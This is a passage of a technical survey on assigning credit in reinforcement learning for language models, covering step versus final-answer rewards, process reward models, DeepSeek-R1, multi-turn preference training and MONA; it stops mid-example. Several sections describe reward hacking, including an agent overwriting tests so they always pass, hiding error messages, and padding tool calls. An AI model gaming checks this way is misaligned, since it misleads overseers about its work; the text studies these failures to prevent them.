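In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, a model with 4 billion parameters completed 86.7% of tasks after ordinary GRPO training. When the model also wrote assessments but received no reward for them, it completed 91.4%, and adding the step rewards raised this to 96.9%. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the figures were 71.9%, 77.3% and 78.1%. Most of the improvement in WebShop therefore came from writing assessments before acting, and very little from the step rewards.

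In *MileGPO*, Qian, Wu and colleagues (2026) take a group of attempts at the same task and look for milestones, which are states that successful attempts pass through. A milestone scores higher if attempts that reach it succeed more often than the group as a whole. Each state's potential depends on how close it is to a milestone. An action earns credit when the potential rises but loses none when it falls, the same one-sided rule that led the bicycle agent to ride in circles. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't the kind of shaping that preserves the best policy. Their method limits the danger by comparing credit among actions from the same state instead of adding it up over the episode. It also penalises movement towards "traps", which are states that appear only in failed attempts and that the agent visits repeatedly.

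Training on step scores alone can fail badly. In *PRPO*, Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026) trained a mathematics model using only the scores that a separate model gave to parts of its solutions. The solutions became shorter until they were meaningless fragments. Ding and colleagues suggest that below-average scores for the early parts made the whole opening less likely, and that a good score later on couldn't compensate. As a rough illustration, if every part scores 0.35 below average, a ten-part solution loses 3.5 points and a one-part fragment loses only 0.35, so stopping early can give a higher total.

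Their remedy is to add the final answer's result, relative to other attempts at the same problem, to every token's score. A model with 1.5 billion parameters then solved 64.4% of 500 test problems, compared with 61.2% after training on final answers alone. The difference is only 16 problems, so it could partly be chance. The collapse is more informative because it shows that the final score was also limiting the effect of the step scores.

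### What a better division can't supply

Dividing a final score among steps can speed up learning by combining evidence from many episodes, so a learner doesn't have to rediscover which steps usually lead to success. This works only if the scores vary. If the vault never opened in a network's training episodes, the network predicts 0 after every switch, so every step reward is 0. Restarting from the middle provides new evidence, but only about how the task tends to end. A self-assessment or a separate step-scoring model may add knowledge from elsewhere, but it also adds errors that the final score didn't have.

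Step rewards that add up exactly to the final score also keep every fault in that score. If they add up to the peak-end judge's scores, episode B still gets a higher total than the better episode A. If a reward model gives higher scores to longer answers, dividing its score can reward each word of padding.

Accurate credit can make it easier to learn a behavior that the score wrongly rewards. In the software-installation example, hiding error messages raised the average score from 2.3 to 4.6. A learner with only the final score has to detect this difference amid everything else that affects the log. With step rewards from accurate predictions, the agent earns 2.3 points more for typing the command that hides the errors than for leaving it out, and it gets this reward immediately. Yet the command lowers the true average return by half a point.

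## Mathematical reasoning graded by answer or by step

Researchers have compared step rewards with final scores most closely in mathematics. Two experiments from 2022 and 2023 started the debate. Language models have since become far better at mathematics, so the error rates below are out of date, but the experiments still help explain what each kind of feedback contributes.

### Wrong answers and wrong reasoning

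Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained a language model with 70 billion parameters on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems whose answers are whole numbers. They counted wrong answers and also counted right answers reached by wrong reasoning. To find the latter, annotators checked 200 solutions with right answers from each version of the model for incorrect steps.

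The model could learn from four sources:

- Solutions written by people, which it imitates step by step.
- Final answers. The model writes 96 solutions to each problem, trains on those that end in the right answer, and repeats the process.
- An outcome reward model, which learns from final answers to predict, after each step, whether the solution will end correctly.
- A step reward model, which learns from human labels to predict whether all the steps so far are correct.

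Either reward model can score 96 solutions to select the best one, or supply the rewards for further training. Without a reward model, the most common answer is selected.

| Training | Selection | Wrong answers | Right answers with wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
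| Written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Written solutions | Step reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Written solutions, then outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Written solutions, then step reward model | Step reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

With a majority vote, training on final answers produced almost as many right answers as training on written solutions. It also needed much less human input, one to four tokens per problem instead of hundreds. But the reasoning was worse. On a problem asking how many face masks a man uses in two days if he needs six a day, the model trained on final answers wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and got the right answer.

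The reasoning figures are rough because the annotators often disagreed. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if an error counted only when both annotators saw it, and 31.7% if it counted when either did. For the 11.4% in the next row, the corresponding range is 4.8% to 18.0%.

The outcome reward model improved the reasoning too, although it had learned only from final answers. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer. When they used this reward model's scores to train a model that had seen only five written solutions, the rate of wrong reasoning fell to 5.5%. They warn that these results may be specific to simple mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to the right answer.

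### 800,000 step labels

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used a harder problem set, MATH, and far more labels. People read solutions written by a version of GPT-4 and marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, usually stopping at the first negative one. The dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. To get the most out of each label, the researchers mainly showed people solutions that their current step reward model had rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer.

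"Let's Verify Step by Step" tested how well a reward model could pick one solution from many, but did not train the solver on these rewards. The solver wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and the solution picked by the step reward model had the right answer 78.2% of the time. An outcome reward model did only slightly better than a majority vote, although it had learned from about ten times as many solutions as the step reward model. On 234 problems from recent exams, with 100 solutions each, the step reward model picked a right answer 72.9% of the time, the outcome reward model 63.8% and a majority vote 61.3%.

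The step reward model scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct. Ten steps at 98% each give a score of 0.82, and 20 such steps give 0.67, so longer solutions are at a slight disadvantage. The outcome reward model had a worse problem, because its performance on the easiest fifth of the test problems fell slightly when it had more solutions to choose from. A larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the reward model overrates.

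### Two advantages of a step label

The experiments seem to disagree about final answers. In the first, replacing the outcome reward model with a step reward model lowered the error only from 14.8% to 14.1%. Lightman and colleagues attribute this small difference to the amount of data. Uesato and colleagues had step labels for 1,560 solutions, while their outcome reward model could learn from about 680,000 (96 for each of 7,118 problems). In the later experiment, a few step labels also worked about as well as many outcome labels, and step labels did better once there were enough of them. The two reward models in the first experiment also weren't independent, because the step reward model started as a copy of the outcome reward model.

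A fair comparison needs the same solutions with different labels. Human labels were too expensive for this, so Lightman and colleagues used their large step reward model to label solutions for much smaller reward models. All the small models learned from identical solutions, and only the labels differed:

| Label | Locates the first mistake | Right answer with wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Each step, by the large model | Yes | Marked wrong |
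| Whole solution, by the large model | No | Marked wrong |
| Final answer, by a program | No | Marked right |

The small models were best at choosing solutions when trained on step labels, regardless of the number of solutions. Models trained on the large model's whole-solution labels came second, and those trained on final-answer checks came last.

The gap between the first two rows is due to credit assignment. Both labels show that a solution is wrong, but only the step labels show where. This matters a lot on hard problems, because almost every solution is wrong. If 95% of solutions fail, the label "wrong" carries 0.07 bits of information. If the first mistake is equally likely to be at any of ten steps, its location adds 3.3 bits.

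The gap between the last two rows is due to false positives, solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning. Lightman and colleagues graded all the chosen solutions by their final answers, so a false positive still counted as a success in the test. Removing false positives from the training labels helped anyway, probably because a reward model that has learned to score a faulty argument highly will also do so when that argument leads to a wrong answer.

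Lightman and colleagues consider the second row the fairer baseline for outcome labels, because false positives may be unusually common in MATH, but they leave the choice to the reader. Either way, the large model's labels are only a substitute for human judgement. The model marked a step as wrong whenever it assigned a negative label a probability above 20%, and it sometimes missed errors.

### Why more data doesn't remove false positives

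*Checking the Checkers* (2026) calls a right answer with wrong reasoning a false positive only if the reward is supposed to reflect valid reasoning.

Some checking errors do no lasting harm. Suppose a checker passes a bad solution with probability ρ⁺ and fails a good one with probability ρ⁻, regardless of what else the solution contains. A policy that produces a share p of good solutions then gets an average score of

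ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) p.

If the grader rewards 10% of bad solutions (ρ⁺) and fails to reward 5% of good ones (ρ⁻), a policy with 60% good solutions scores 61% and one with 70% scores 69.5%. The better policy still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from 10 points to 8.5, so the learner needs about 40% more episodes to detect it.

Grading by answer can also produce errors that favour a particular method. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by striking out both sixes gets 1/4, which is right. The same trick works for 19/95 and 26/65. If a training set contained only fractions like these, striking out digits would score 100%, and a pupil who divided properly but slipped once in 20 problems would score 95%. Repeating the set would only make the learner more certain that the trick is better. A new kind of problem, such as 13/39, would expose the trick, because striking out the threes gives 1/9 instead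 of 1/3, but someone who checked the steps would reject it the first time it was used.

More scores of the same kind therefore improve credit assignment, but they don't remove false positives, which are a fault in the specification. Programs graded by automatic tests have the same weakness. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports that 8.8% of rewarded attempts were false positives under a stricter set of tests. Close to half of these contained incorrect code, and the rest included acceptable programs that the stricter tests had wrongly rejected. The paper attributes the false positives to selection rather than learning, so they aren't evidence that training taught the model to look for gaps in the tests.

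Researchers disagree about how often final-answer training produces bad reasoning in newer models. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) used a second language model to check solutions for reasoning errors and concluded that the training encourages correct reasoning. On the other side, *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) had a separate model try to predict the answer from the question and the written reasoning. The two conclusions are compatible. Sound steps usually lead to right answers more often than unsound ones, so rewarding answers favours sound steps on average but doesn't prevent exceptions.

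### DeepSeek-R1 and the return to final answers

*DeepSeek-R1*, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, describes a first model, R1-Zero, which started as a strong language model and learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone. It received one reward for a correct final answer and another, equally weighted, for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. A program checked the mathematics, and tests checked the code. Training was group-relative, with 16 attempts per problem, and ran for 10,400 training steps of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts. The model's accuracy on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

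DeepSeek says it did not use learned reward models on reasoning tasks because, during large-scale training, the system learned to get high scores from them without solving the task. Retraining the reward models to prevent this would also have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the process. The original report also describes a failed early attempt to use step reward models, which *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct.

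The objection about reward hacking applies to any learned reward model, including one that scores only final answers. So DeepSeek was mainly choosing a fixed rule over a learned reward model, and the rules available for mathematics check final answers.

A model that makes many attempts can still learn which steps are better from one score per attempt, as in the two-step task. Sullivan and Koller (2025) prove that, under mild assumptions, group-relative training contains an implicit step reward.

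Jia and colleagues cite DeepSeek's result to support their view that any gap between outcome and step supervision probably comes from current algorithms. The result shows that grading only final answers can be enough for a capable model with millions of attempts. But DeepSeek gave up on step reward models early, so there is no comparison at full scale. Good step labels might have achieved the same result with fewer attempts.

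The theorem behind Jia and colleagues' view also leaves out false positives. It assumes that the final score is the sum of the step rewards, so a bad step lowers the score even when the answer is right. They mention catching such steps as an advantage of step labels, but their formal model doesn't include that advantage.

Lightman and colleagues came closest to testing the claim with the large model's whole-solution labels, which contain few false positives. Step labels still worked better. Better algorithms might close that gap, but a solution was labeled correct only if every step was correct, so its label is a product of step scores and not a sum. Ren and Xie's vault-like tasks show that whole-episode labels can be far less informative in this case, whatever the algorithm.

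### What a right answer leaves out

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, neither of which its reward penalized. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek first trained on several thousand examples of readable reasoning, then added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. The language reward slightly reduced performance, but people preferred the result.

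DeepSeek did use learned reward models for requests without a checkable answer. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning, while the safety model scored the whole response. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them risked reward hacking.

Proofs are harder still to grade, because the reasoning itself must be checked and there may be no final number. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a language model trained to find errors in proofs, with a second layer of checking to catch reported errors that don't exist. The model that writes the proofs learns to find and fix problems in them before submitting them. A verdict on a complete proof can still be a single score per episode, but it measures whether the argument is valid, which a check of the final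 answer doesn't.

### Adding step scores to final answers

By 2026, many researchers were trying to combine answer-level and step-level feedback. *VeriGate* (2026) describes the difficulty as adding step scores without losing the reliability of checked answers. It uses a step reward model only when every attempt at a problem has failed, a case in which group-relative training has no signal of its own.

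*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) used this rule to compare several step reward models on six sets of mathematics problems. Training on final answers alone raised average accuracy from 59.2% to 63.0%. Only the paper's own step reward model did substantially better, so the quality of the step scores seems to matter more than having them.

*ConsensusBench* (2026) measures progress by the share of expected intermediate results, such as equations and values, that a solution contains. It gives three ways to combine this share with the final answer: a weighted sum, a rule that puts the final answer first, and a schedule based on curriculum learning. A weighted sum can score a wrong solution above a right one if the intermediate results count for too much. For example, if they have 1.5 times the weight of the answer, a wrong solution with nine of ten expected results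 scores 1.35, while a right solution with two of ten scores 1.30.

Ding and colleagues introduced PRPO to stop solutions from collapsing into fragments, but its particular formula accounts for little of its gain over training on final answers alone. PRPO solved 64.4% of the 500 test problems. Simply adding the average step score to the final result gave 64.0%, and a method that relies on the lowest step score gave 64.2%, so the differences are only one or two problems. Running the step reward model also lengthened each training step from 47 to 81 seconds. In the same time, training on final answers could have run for about 70% more steps, and Ding and colleagues don't report how much that would have helped.

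Where one step ends and the next begins mattered much more. PRPO cuts a solution at points where the model was least certain about its next token. When Ding and colleagues cut at regular intervals instead, accuracy fell to 29.8%, and with random cuts it fell to 2.4%. The same model had solved 49.8% before this training, with four worked examples in its prompt. Badly placed step scores therefore greatly reduced accuracy, even though the reward included the final result. This supports DeepSeek's complaint that steps are hard to define.

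### Step scores that rose while the work got worse

Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, compared the two kinds of feedback outside mathematics. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model to edit film trailers using software tools. Three types of task involved choosing, ordering and trimming shots. The fourth, Fine Cut, involved adding sound and transitions, and took the untrained model 87 turns on average, compared with 15 to 22 for the others.

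The final score was based on a comparison with the real trailer, a language model's judgment of the result, or both. A different language model rated each turn to produce the step scores. Zhao and colleagues tried keeping the step scores' weight at 0.5 for all 50 training updates, and also reducing it to zero between updates 20 and 30.

| Training | Three shorter task types | Fine Cut | All tasks | Runs cut off |
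|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.284 | 1.5% |
| Final score only | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.413 | 0.3% |
| With step scores, fixed weight | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.334 | 44.1% |
| With step scores, weight reduced to zero | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.447 | 6.2% |

With the fixed weight, the step scores kept rising after update 30 while the final scores fell. The step scores rewarded inspecting footage, reasoning and reconsidering, which are useful in moderation, but the model learned to do more and more of them. It made an average of 166 tool calls per run, compared with 52 after training on the final score alone, and in 44.1% of runs it used up its budget before finishing.

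This is reward hacking, though the rating model may have scored each action as sensible. Checking the footage again is often a good idea, and the harm appears only later, when there is no time left to deliver the trailer. The bicycle agent in the last section circled because it could collect the same bonus repeatedly. Here, extra turns didn't automatically earn extra reward, because Zhao and colleagues compared each step score with the scores of other runs at the same turn. But a turn spent on careful inspection could still score better than one spent finishing the job.

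Step scores did help with Fine Cut, even at a fixed weight. The model that supplied them scored the untrained model's Fine Cut runs as a more even mix of good and bad turns than its other runs. A single final score treats all turns in a run alike, which may be why it helped less there. However, Fine Cut had only 26 test tasks, from six films.

More detailed feedback wasn't always better. Zhao and colleagues also trained the model to match, token by token, the predictions of a copy of itself that received extra information. The trained model scored 0.277 overall when the copy received the reference answer, slightly below the untrained model, and 0.044 when the copy received advice on each turn.

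Reducing the weight to zero kept most of the early benefit of the step scores and avoided most of the harm. Zhao and colleagues chose the timing after seeing the fixed-weight run go wrong. They could notice the problem only because they also had final scores, since the step scores improved steadily throughout.

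## One judgement for a whole conversation

Scoring single turns encouraged too many extra steps in the film-trailer experiment, but scoring single replies in a conversation can discourage an extra step that would help the user.

### A question that looks worse than a guess

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how long a football match lasts. The user could mean association football, with 90 minutes of play, or American football, with 60. The chatbot can guess "90 minutes" or ask which sport the user means. Assume that 60% of users mean association football, and that users who get the wrong answer give up in annoyance. Assume also that a right answer adds 10 points to the score and that making the user answer a question subtracts 1.

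| First reply | Rated by itself | User means association football | User means American football | Average for the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "90 minutes" | 8 | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| "Which sport?" | 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The ratings in the second column are invented, but someone who sees only the first reply could easily give them, since one reply is a complete answer and the other contains no answer. A chatbot trained to maximise the rating of each reply would guess instead of asking a question. Adding up the ratings over the conversation wouldn't fix this, because every further question would earn another 3 points, whether or not it was needed.

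Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that chatbots often guess what users mean because annotators usually rank candidates for the next reply without seeing what follows, and so may prefer a complete but presumptuous answer. This is speculation, but the remedy they tested doesn't depend on it. The user answers the clarifying question, and the judgement is based on the chatbot's next reply.

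They used search queries that different annotators had answered differently. Each answer stood for one simulated user, and a clarifying question's score was the share of users who ended up with the answer they expected. In the football example, the question would score 100% and the guess 60%. If a question and a direct answer tied, the direct answer won. This method improved F1 (a measure that penalises both missing and wrong answers) by 4–5% across three models compared with ordinary preference labels.

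Judging the complete conversation also shows when a question is unnecessary. If users who get the wrong answer simply correct the chatbot, at a cost of 1 point, the guess averages 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 9 = 9.6 points and beats the question. In general, asking pays if

chance of a wrong guess × loss from a wrong guess > cost of the question.

A rating of the whole conversation can therefore express the goal better than ratings of its parts, even if people give the ending too much weight. But it makes credit assignment difficult. After a ten-turn conversation, the learner has only one judgement from which to work out, for example, that a question in the first turn made the difference.

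### Preferences between complete conversations

*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) develops a method in which an evaluator compares two complete conversations that started from the same topic or request. The state is the conversation so far, an action is one entire reply, and the user's messages are part of the environment. The preferences don't have to follow the Bradley–Terry model and may even be cyclic, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. The goal is therefore a policy that no other policy beats, like the von Neumann winner described earlier.

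To improve single replies, the learner needs a value for each one. Shani and colleagues define it as

Q(x, y) = average probability that the evaluator prefers the finished conversation to one by policy π′.

Here x is the conversation so far, y is the reply, and the current policy π writes the remaining replies. The full definition also subtracts a penalty, with weight α, for moving away from a reference model μ. Unusually, π′ starts a new conversation from the beginning instead of continuing from x. A reply may be the best one available at a point that a good policy would never have reached, and comparing it with other continuations from that point wouldn't reveal this.

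In the football example, suppose π′ always guesses and the evaluator follows the Bradley–Terry model with the points in the table. A conversation that includes the question scores 9 points. The evaluator prefers it to an immediate right answer 27% of the time and to a wrong one almost always, so asking has a value of 0.6 × 0.27 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.56. Guessing has a value of 0.50 because it is being compared with guessing.

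If the evaluator always picks the conversation with more points, however, the value of asking falls to 0.40. The guess now wins 60% of the comparisons by 1 point each and loses the rest by 9 points each, but the margins don't affect the evaluator's choices. Preferences between complete conversations can therefore still favour the guess, even though asking scores 3 points more on average.

The algorithm, MTPO, computes Q for the current policy against itself and then updates the policy in every state:

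π_new(y | x) ∝ μ(y | x)^(αη) × π(y | x)^(1 − αη) × exp(η Q(x, y)),

where η is the step size. Replies that tend to lead to a win become more likely, while the first factor pulls the policy back towards the reference model. Shani and colleagues prove that the policies converge to the unique equilibrium of the penalised game. After t updates, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from it, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, is at most

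32 H B² / (α²(t + 1)),

where H is the number of turns and B is a bound on the size of the Q-values. For ten turns with two equally likely replies each and α = 0.1, this comes to about 246,000/(t + 1). The theorem shows that the process settles down, but says little about how fast. It also assumes exact Q-values, so it doesn't give the number of conversations a learner needs.

In the main experiment, one small language model played a teacher and another played a student with particular habits, such as preferring discussions to lectures. Gemini Ultra, a large Google model, supplied the preferences, so the results measure agreement with that model, not with people. The single-reply baseline learned from Gemini Ultra's comparisons of two replies at the same point, judged by their likely effect on the whole conversation. The table gives win rates over 1,000 conversations, also judged by Gemini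 Ultra. "Multi-turn RLHF" fits a Bradley–Terry reward model to complete conversations. The MTPO results are for a variant that mixes the reference model into the policy it plays against.

| Comparison | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn RLHF against single-reply RLHF | 54.8% | 82.0% |
| MTPO against single-reply RLHF | 72.3% | 93–95% |
| MTPO against multi-turn RLHF | 71.2% | 86.1% |

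(The range is there because the paper's two figures for that pairing don't add up to 100%.)

Another baseline makes these results harder to interpret. Shani and colleagues also continued the conversation to the end after each of the two replies and let the judge compare the results. This made no visible difference, though it should have helped a lot if single-reply labels fail mainly because the judge can't see the consequences. The system trained on predicted effects won 51.5% of its comparisons with the one trained on actual continuations. Shani and colleagues suggest that such labels go out of date as the policy changes and cover only comparisons between replies with the same history. Part of MTPO's advantage may therefore come from fresh feedback on its own conversations.

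They also tested how much worse a learner performs when trained on preferences instead of an explicit reward. In a simulated car sale, the dealer's reward was the sale price. With fresh feedback throughout training, a learner trained on the price reached an average reward of 58.4, and MTPO, trained only on preferences, reached 57.1. When the learners instead used models fitted to recorded preferences, MTPO reached 58.6 and multi-turn RLHF reached 53.2. So preferences were nearly as useful as prices, at least in this task.

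### Trying two replies from the same point

A text conversation is easy to rewind, so researchers can measure the effect of one reply more directly. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called REFUEL that does this. The model talks to a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn, writes two different replies, y and y′, and continues both conversations to the end. A reward model then gives each complete conversation one score, r for the one with y and r′ for the one with y′. The difference r − r′ is an unbiased estimate of how much better y is than y′, given how the current model and the simulated user behave afterwards.

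The new policy π minimises the average of

[(1/η) (ln π(y | x)/π_t(y | x) − ln π(y′ | x)/π_t(y′ | x)) − (r − r′)]²,

where π_t is the current policy. In the football example, let y be the question and y′ the guess. The difference is −1 in 60% of the pairs and +9 in the rest, which averages 3. With η = 0.1, a perfect fit makes asking e^0.3, or 1.35, times as likely relative to guessing. Most individual pairs favour the wrong reply, but REFUEL uses the size of the difference as well as its sign. A method that keeps only the winner of each pair, as DPO does, would learn to guess.

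Gao and colleagues prove that REFUEL can match any policy that its own conversations cover well, if the regression error is small. The bound contains probability ratios for entire replies, so it has the same weakness for long texts as the earlier coverage results.

The experiments separate two possible improvements. One is to train replies at any turn, using the score of the complete conversation, instead of only the last reply. The other is to let the model write the earlier replies itself. Recorded conversations contain another model's replies, so a model trained on them may later find itself in situations it never practised. Gao and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on conversations of up to five turns, with a model of 70 billion parameters as the user. GPT-4 then compared the results with those of the untrained model. All four rows below use the same kind of regression:

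| Replies trained | Earlier replies come from | Win rate, turn 1 | Win rate, turn 5 | Average of five turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last only | Recorded conversations | 60.0% | 48.4% | 51.5% |
| Last only | The model itself | 55.2% | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| Any turn | Recorded conversations | 58.3% | 54.6% | 54.2% |
| Any turn | The model itself (REFUEL) | 55.2% | 58.6% | 56.6% |

Each change adds about 2.5 points to the average. With 500 test conversations, the standard error of one win rate is about 2.2 points, so the overall pattern is more convincing than any single difference. The same caution applies to the claim that REFUEL outperforms the 70-billion-parameter model in long conversations. REFUEL was ahead by 3 to 4 points at turns 4 and 5, but the larger model did better at the first three turns and on average (61.2%).

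In a second test, the user's messages came from two existing datasets. REFUEL won 82.8% of comparisons with the untrained model on one dataset and 79.6% on the other, while the best alternatives won 80.2% and 73.4%. Because the messages were fixed in advance, a clarifying question would have gone unanswered. The test therefore measures whether a model can build on its own earlier replies, but not whether it can find out what someone wants.

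### What a simulated user gets wrong

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) focus on clarifying questions in *CollabLLM*. For each candidate reply, they simulate three continuations of up to two further turns each and average the scores of the resulting conversations. The score combines task success, a length penalty and a language model's rating of how interactive the conversation was. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user. It is given the goal, such as a finished article, but is instructed to start with vague requests, make occasional mistakes and save effort.

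One of their examples closely resembles the football case. A user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplies code straight away but makes unrequested changes, such as removing common words. The other first asks about the user's requirements. A language model that rated only immediate helpfulness scored the code higher. A check of task success gave both replies zero, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. The question scored much higher when the replies were rated using simulated conversations.

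In tests with simulated users, the best version of CollabLLM solved 16.5% of hard mathematics problems, compared with 12.5% for the original model when prompted to ask questions. On programming tasks, its code passed 13.0% of the time, compared with 11.0% for the prompted model.

Simulated users introduce an error that more simulations can't remove. Suppose 80% of users mean association football, so guessing is worth 8 points on average. Asking is worth 9 if users' annoyance at the question takes off 1 point, but only 7 if it takes off 3. If simulated users lose 1 point and real users lose 3, training would teach the chatbot to ask when it should guess. Averaging over more simulated conversations would only make the estimate for simulated users more precise. Wu and colleagues tell simulated users to begin vaguely, which could have a similar effect because questions are more useful when a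 user has left out important details. Their cut-off after two turns also leaves out any later effects.

CollabLLM may ask for clarification too often. On a separate set of questions, it did so in 53% of the ambiguous cases, up from 16% for the original model, but also in 28% of the unambiguous ones, up from 10%. The simulated user may not be the cause, since this version had trained only on programming conversations.

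Testing with the same kind of simulated user can hide such errors. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, describes a similar risk when training and evaluation signals rest on the same assumptions about what counts as progress. Zhang and colleagues partly guarded against this by using one model to simulate users in training and another in the tests, but both sets of simulated users may well be unrealistically patient.

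Wu and colleagues also tested their system with 201 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who each wrote a document with one of three assistants over at least eight turns. They report 17.6% higher satisfaction with CollabLLM, and participants spent 10.4% less time than with the original model. Some complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given. The study shows that people benefited from the training as a whole, but not how much the simulated future turns contributed, because none of the assistants had received the same training with rewards for single replies. Wu and colleagues made that comparison only with simulated users.

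### Learning from the user's next message

Users react to replies during ordinary use, and *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turns their next message into feedback on the reply before it. A judge model reads both and votes several times for +1, 0 or −1, and the majority becomes the score. The judge treats a repeated request, for example, as a sign of dissatisfaction. If the message contains a correction, such as "you should have checked the file first", the judge also condenses it into a hint. The system then computes which words the agent would have favoured if it had seen the hint, and trains it to favour them. Corrections are rarer than scores but contain much more information, because they show what to change.

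Wang and colleagues report that an agent adapted to a user's preferences within about 10.3 sessions. The users, who were also simulated, had different professions and preferences.

Scoring a reply by the user's next message gives quick feedback and makes credit assignment much easier, but it can have the same fault as rating each reply alone. In the football example, users who wanted "90 minutes" say thanks, which earns +1, while those who wanted the other sport leave without sending a message, so every score the guess receives is +1. After a clarifying question, the user names a sport, which a judge would probably score 0. Even if all the annoyed users stayed to complain, earning the guess −1 each time, it would average 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2 and still beat the question.

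This matters less for a personal agent. If its only user always means American football, a single correction can remove the need to ask again. A chatbot that serves many people could learn the wrong lesson from the same correction, because the next user may mean the other sport.

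## Long agent tasks scored only at the end

Judging a conversation by its result can show the value of a step that looks bad by itself, such as a clarifying question. It can also reward a step that the evaluator would have rejected if they had seen it. This risk is greatest with agents, systems that carry out long tasks using software tools, because people rarely read everything an agent does.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair a program and scores each attempt 1 if the program's tests pass and 0 otherwise. In 10% of attempts, the agent overwrites the tests with ones that always pass, so it scores 1 even if the program is still broken. It repairs the program in 20% of the other attempts. The average score is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28. With this average as the baseline, REINFORCE multiplies the gradient of each token's log-probability by 0.72 in every attempt that scores 1, including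 the tokens of the command that overwrote the tests.

Overwriting the tests raises the average score from 0.2 to 1, so 0.8 points is the correct credit for that step under this score. More attempts or better credit assignment therefore wouldn't discourage it, just as they wouldn't discourage the command that hid error messages in the earlier example.

Someone who read each command could subtract points for the overwriting, but the penalty would have to be large. With a penalty of 0.5, an attempt that overwrites the tests still earns 0.5, compared with 0.2 for one that doesn't. Training would also favour any version of the trick the reader missed.

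### Judging the process instead of the result

A more radical answer is to leave the result out of training altogether. *The spectrum* (2022), an essay by Stuhlmüller and Byun of the research organisation Ought, argues for this. In a process-based system, people understand how the task divides into parts, and developers train each part on judgements of its own work. In an outcome-based system, they instead optimise all the parts together for the final result.

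People already trust many things because of the process behind them. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed. Stuhlmüller and Byun give the example of a person deciding whether to take iron supplements. The person clarifies the question, searches for studies, discards those with the wrong population or a high risk of bias, and summarises the rest. Someone can check each step without waiting to see whether the supplements help.

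Ought gives two reasons to prefer this approach. First, many important tasks have no usable outcome data. Nobody can train a system on thousands of 30-year forecasts and wait for the results, so a field that relies on outcomes will make faster progress on persuading people in short conversations than on long-term policy. Second, a system can't game an outcome measure that isn't used in its training. Any measurable outcome is a stand-in for what people want, and tampering with the measurement may be easier for a capable enough system than doing the work.

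The essay also concedes the main objection, that training a whole system for one metric almost always gives a better score on that metric. In image recognition and language processing, systems trained as a whole replaced more structured ones, which now score much worse on standard benchmarks. Stuhlmüller and Byun hope that good methods for judging process will reduce the pressure to switch to training whole systems this way, and they would accept small amounts of outcome-based training.

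*Thoughts on process based supervision*, a later essay, describes a more modest version of the idea that aims to avoid accidentally rewarding an AI for directly dangerous actions. It traces this version to Holden Karnofsky, who got it mainly from Paul Christiano. According to a January 2025 update to the essay, the idea is now also known as MONA.

### Counting only the current step

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned the idea into a training method. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An ordinary learner in state s chooses the action a that maximises

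r(s, a) + the average sum of all later rewards.

A MONA learner maximises only

r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a),

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The learner can still carry out long plans, but only because the overseer approves of each step towards them. Later rewards never flow back to earlier actions.

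The method targets multi-step reward hacking, which Farquhar and colleagues define as a strategy with a high return that the designer wouldn't want and that needs at least two steps, neither of which is enough by itself. In their first test environment, a language model received a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it and then wrote a program. One reward depended on whether the tests were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. A second, with ten times the weight, depended on how many of those tests the program passed. With invented scores, the choice of tests looks like this:

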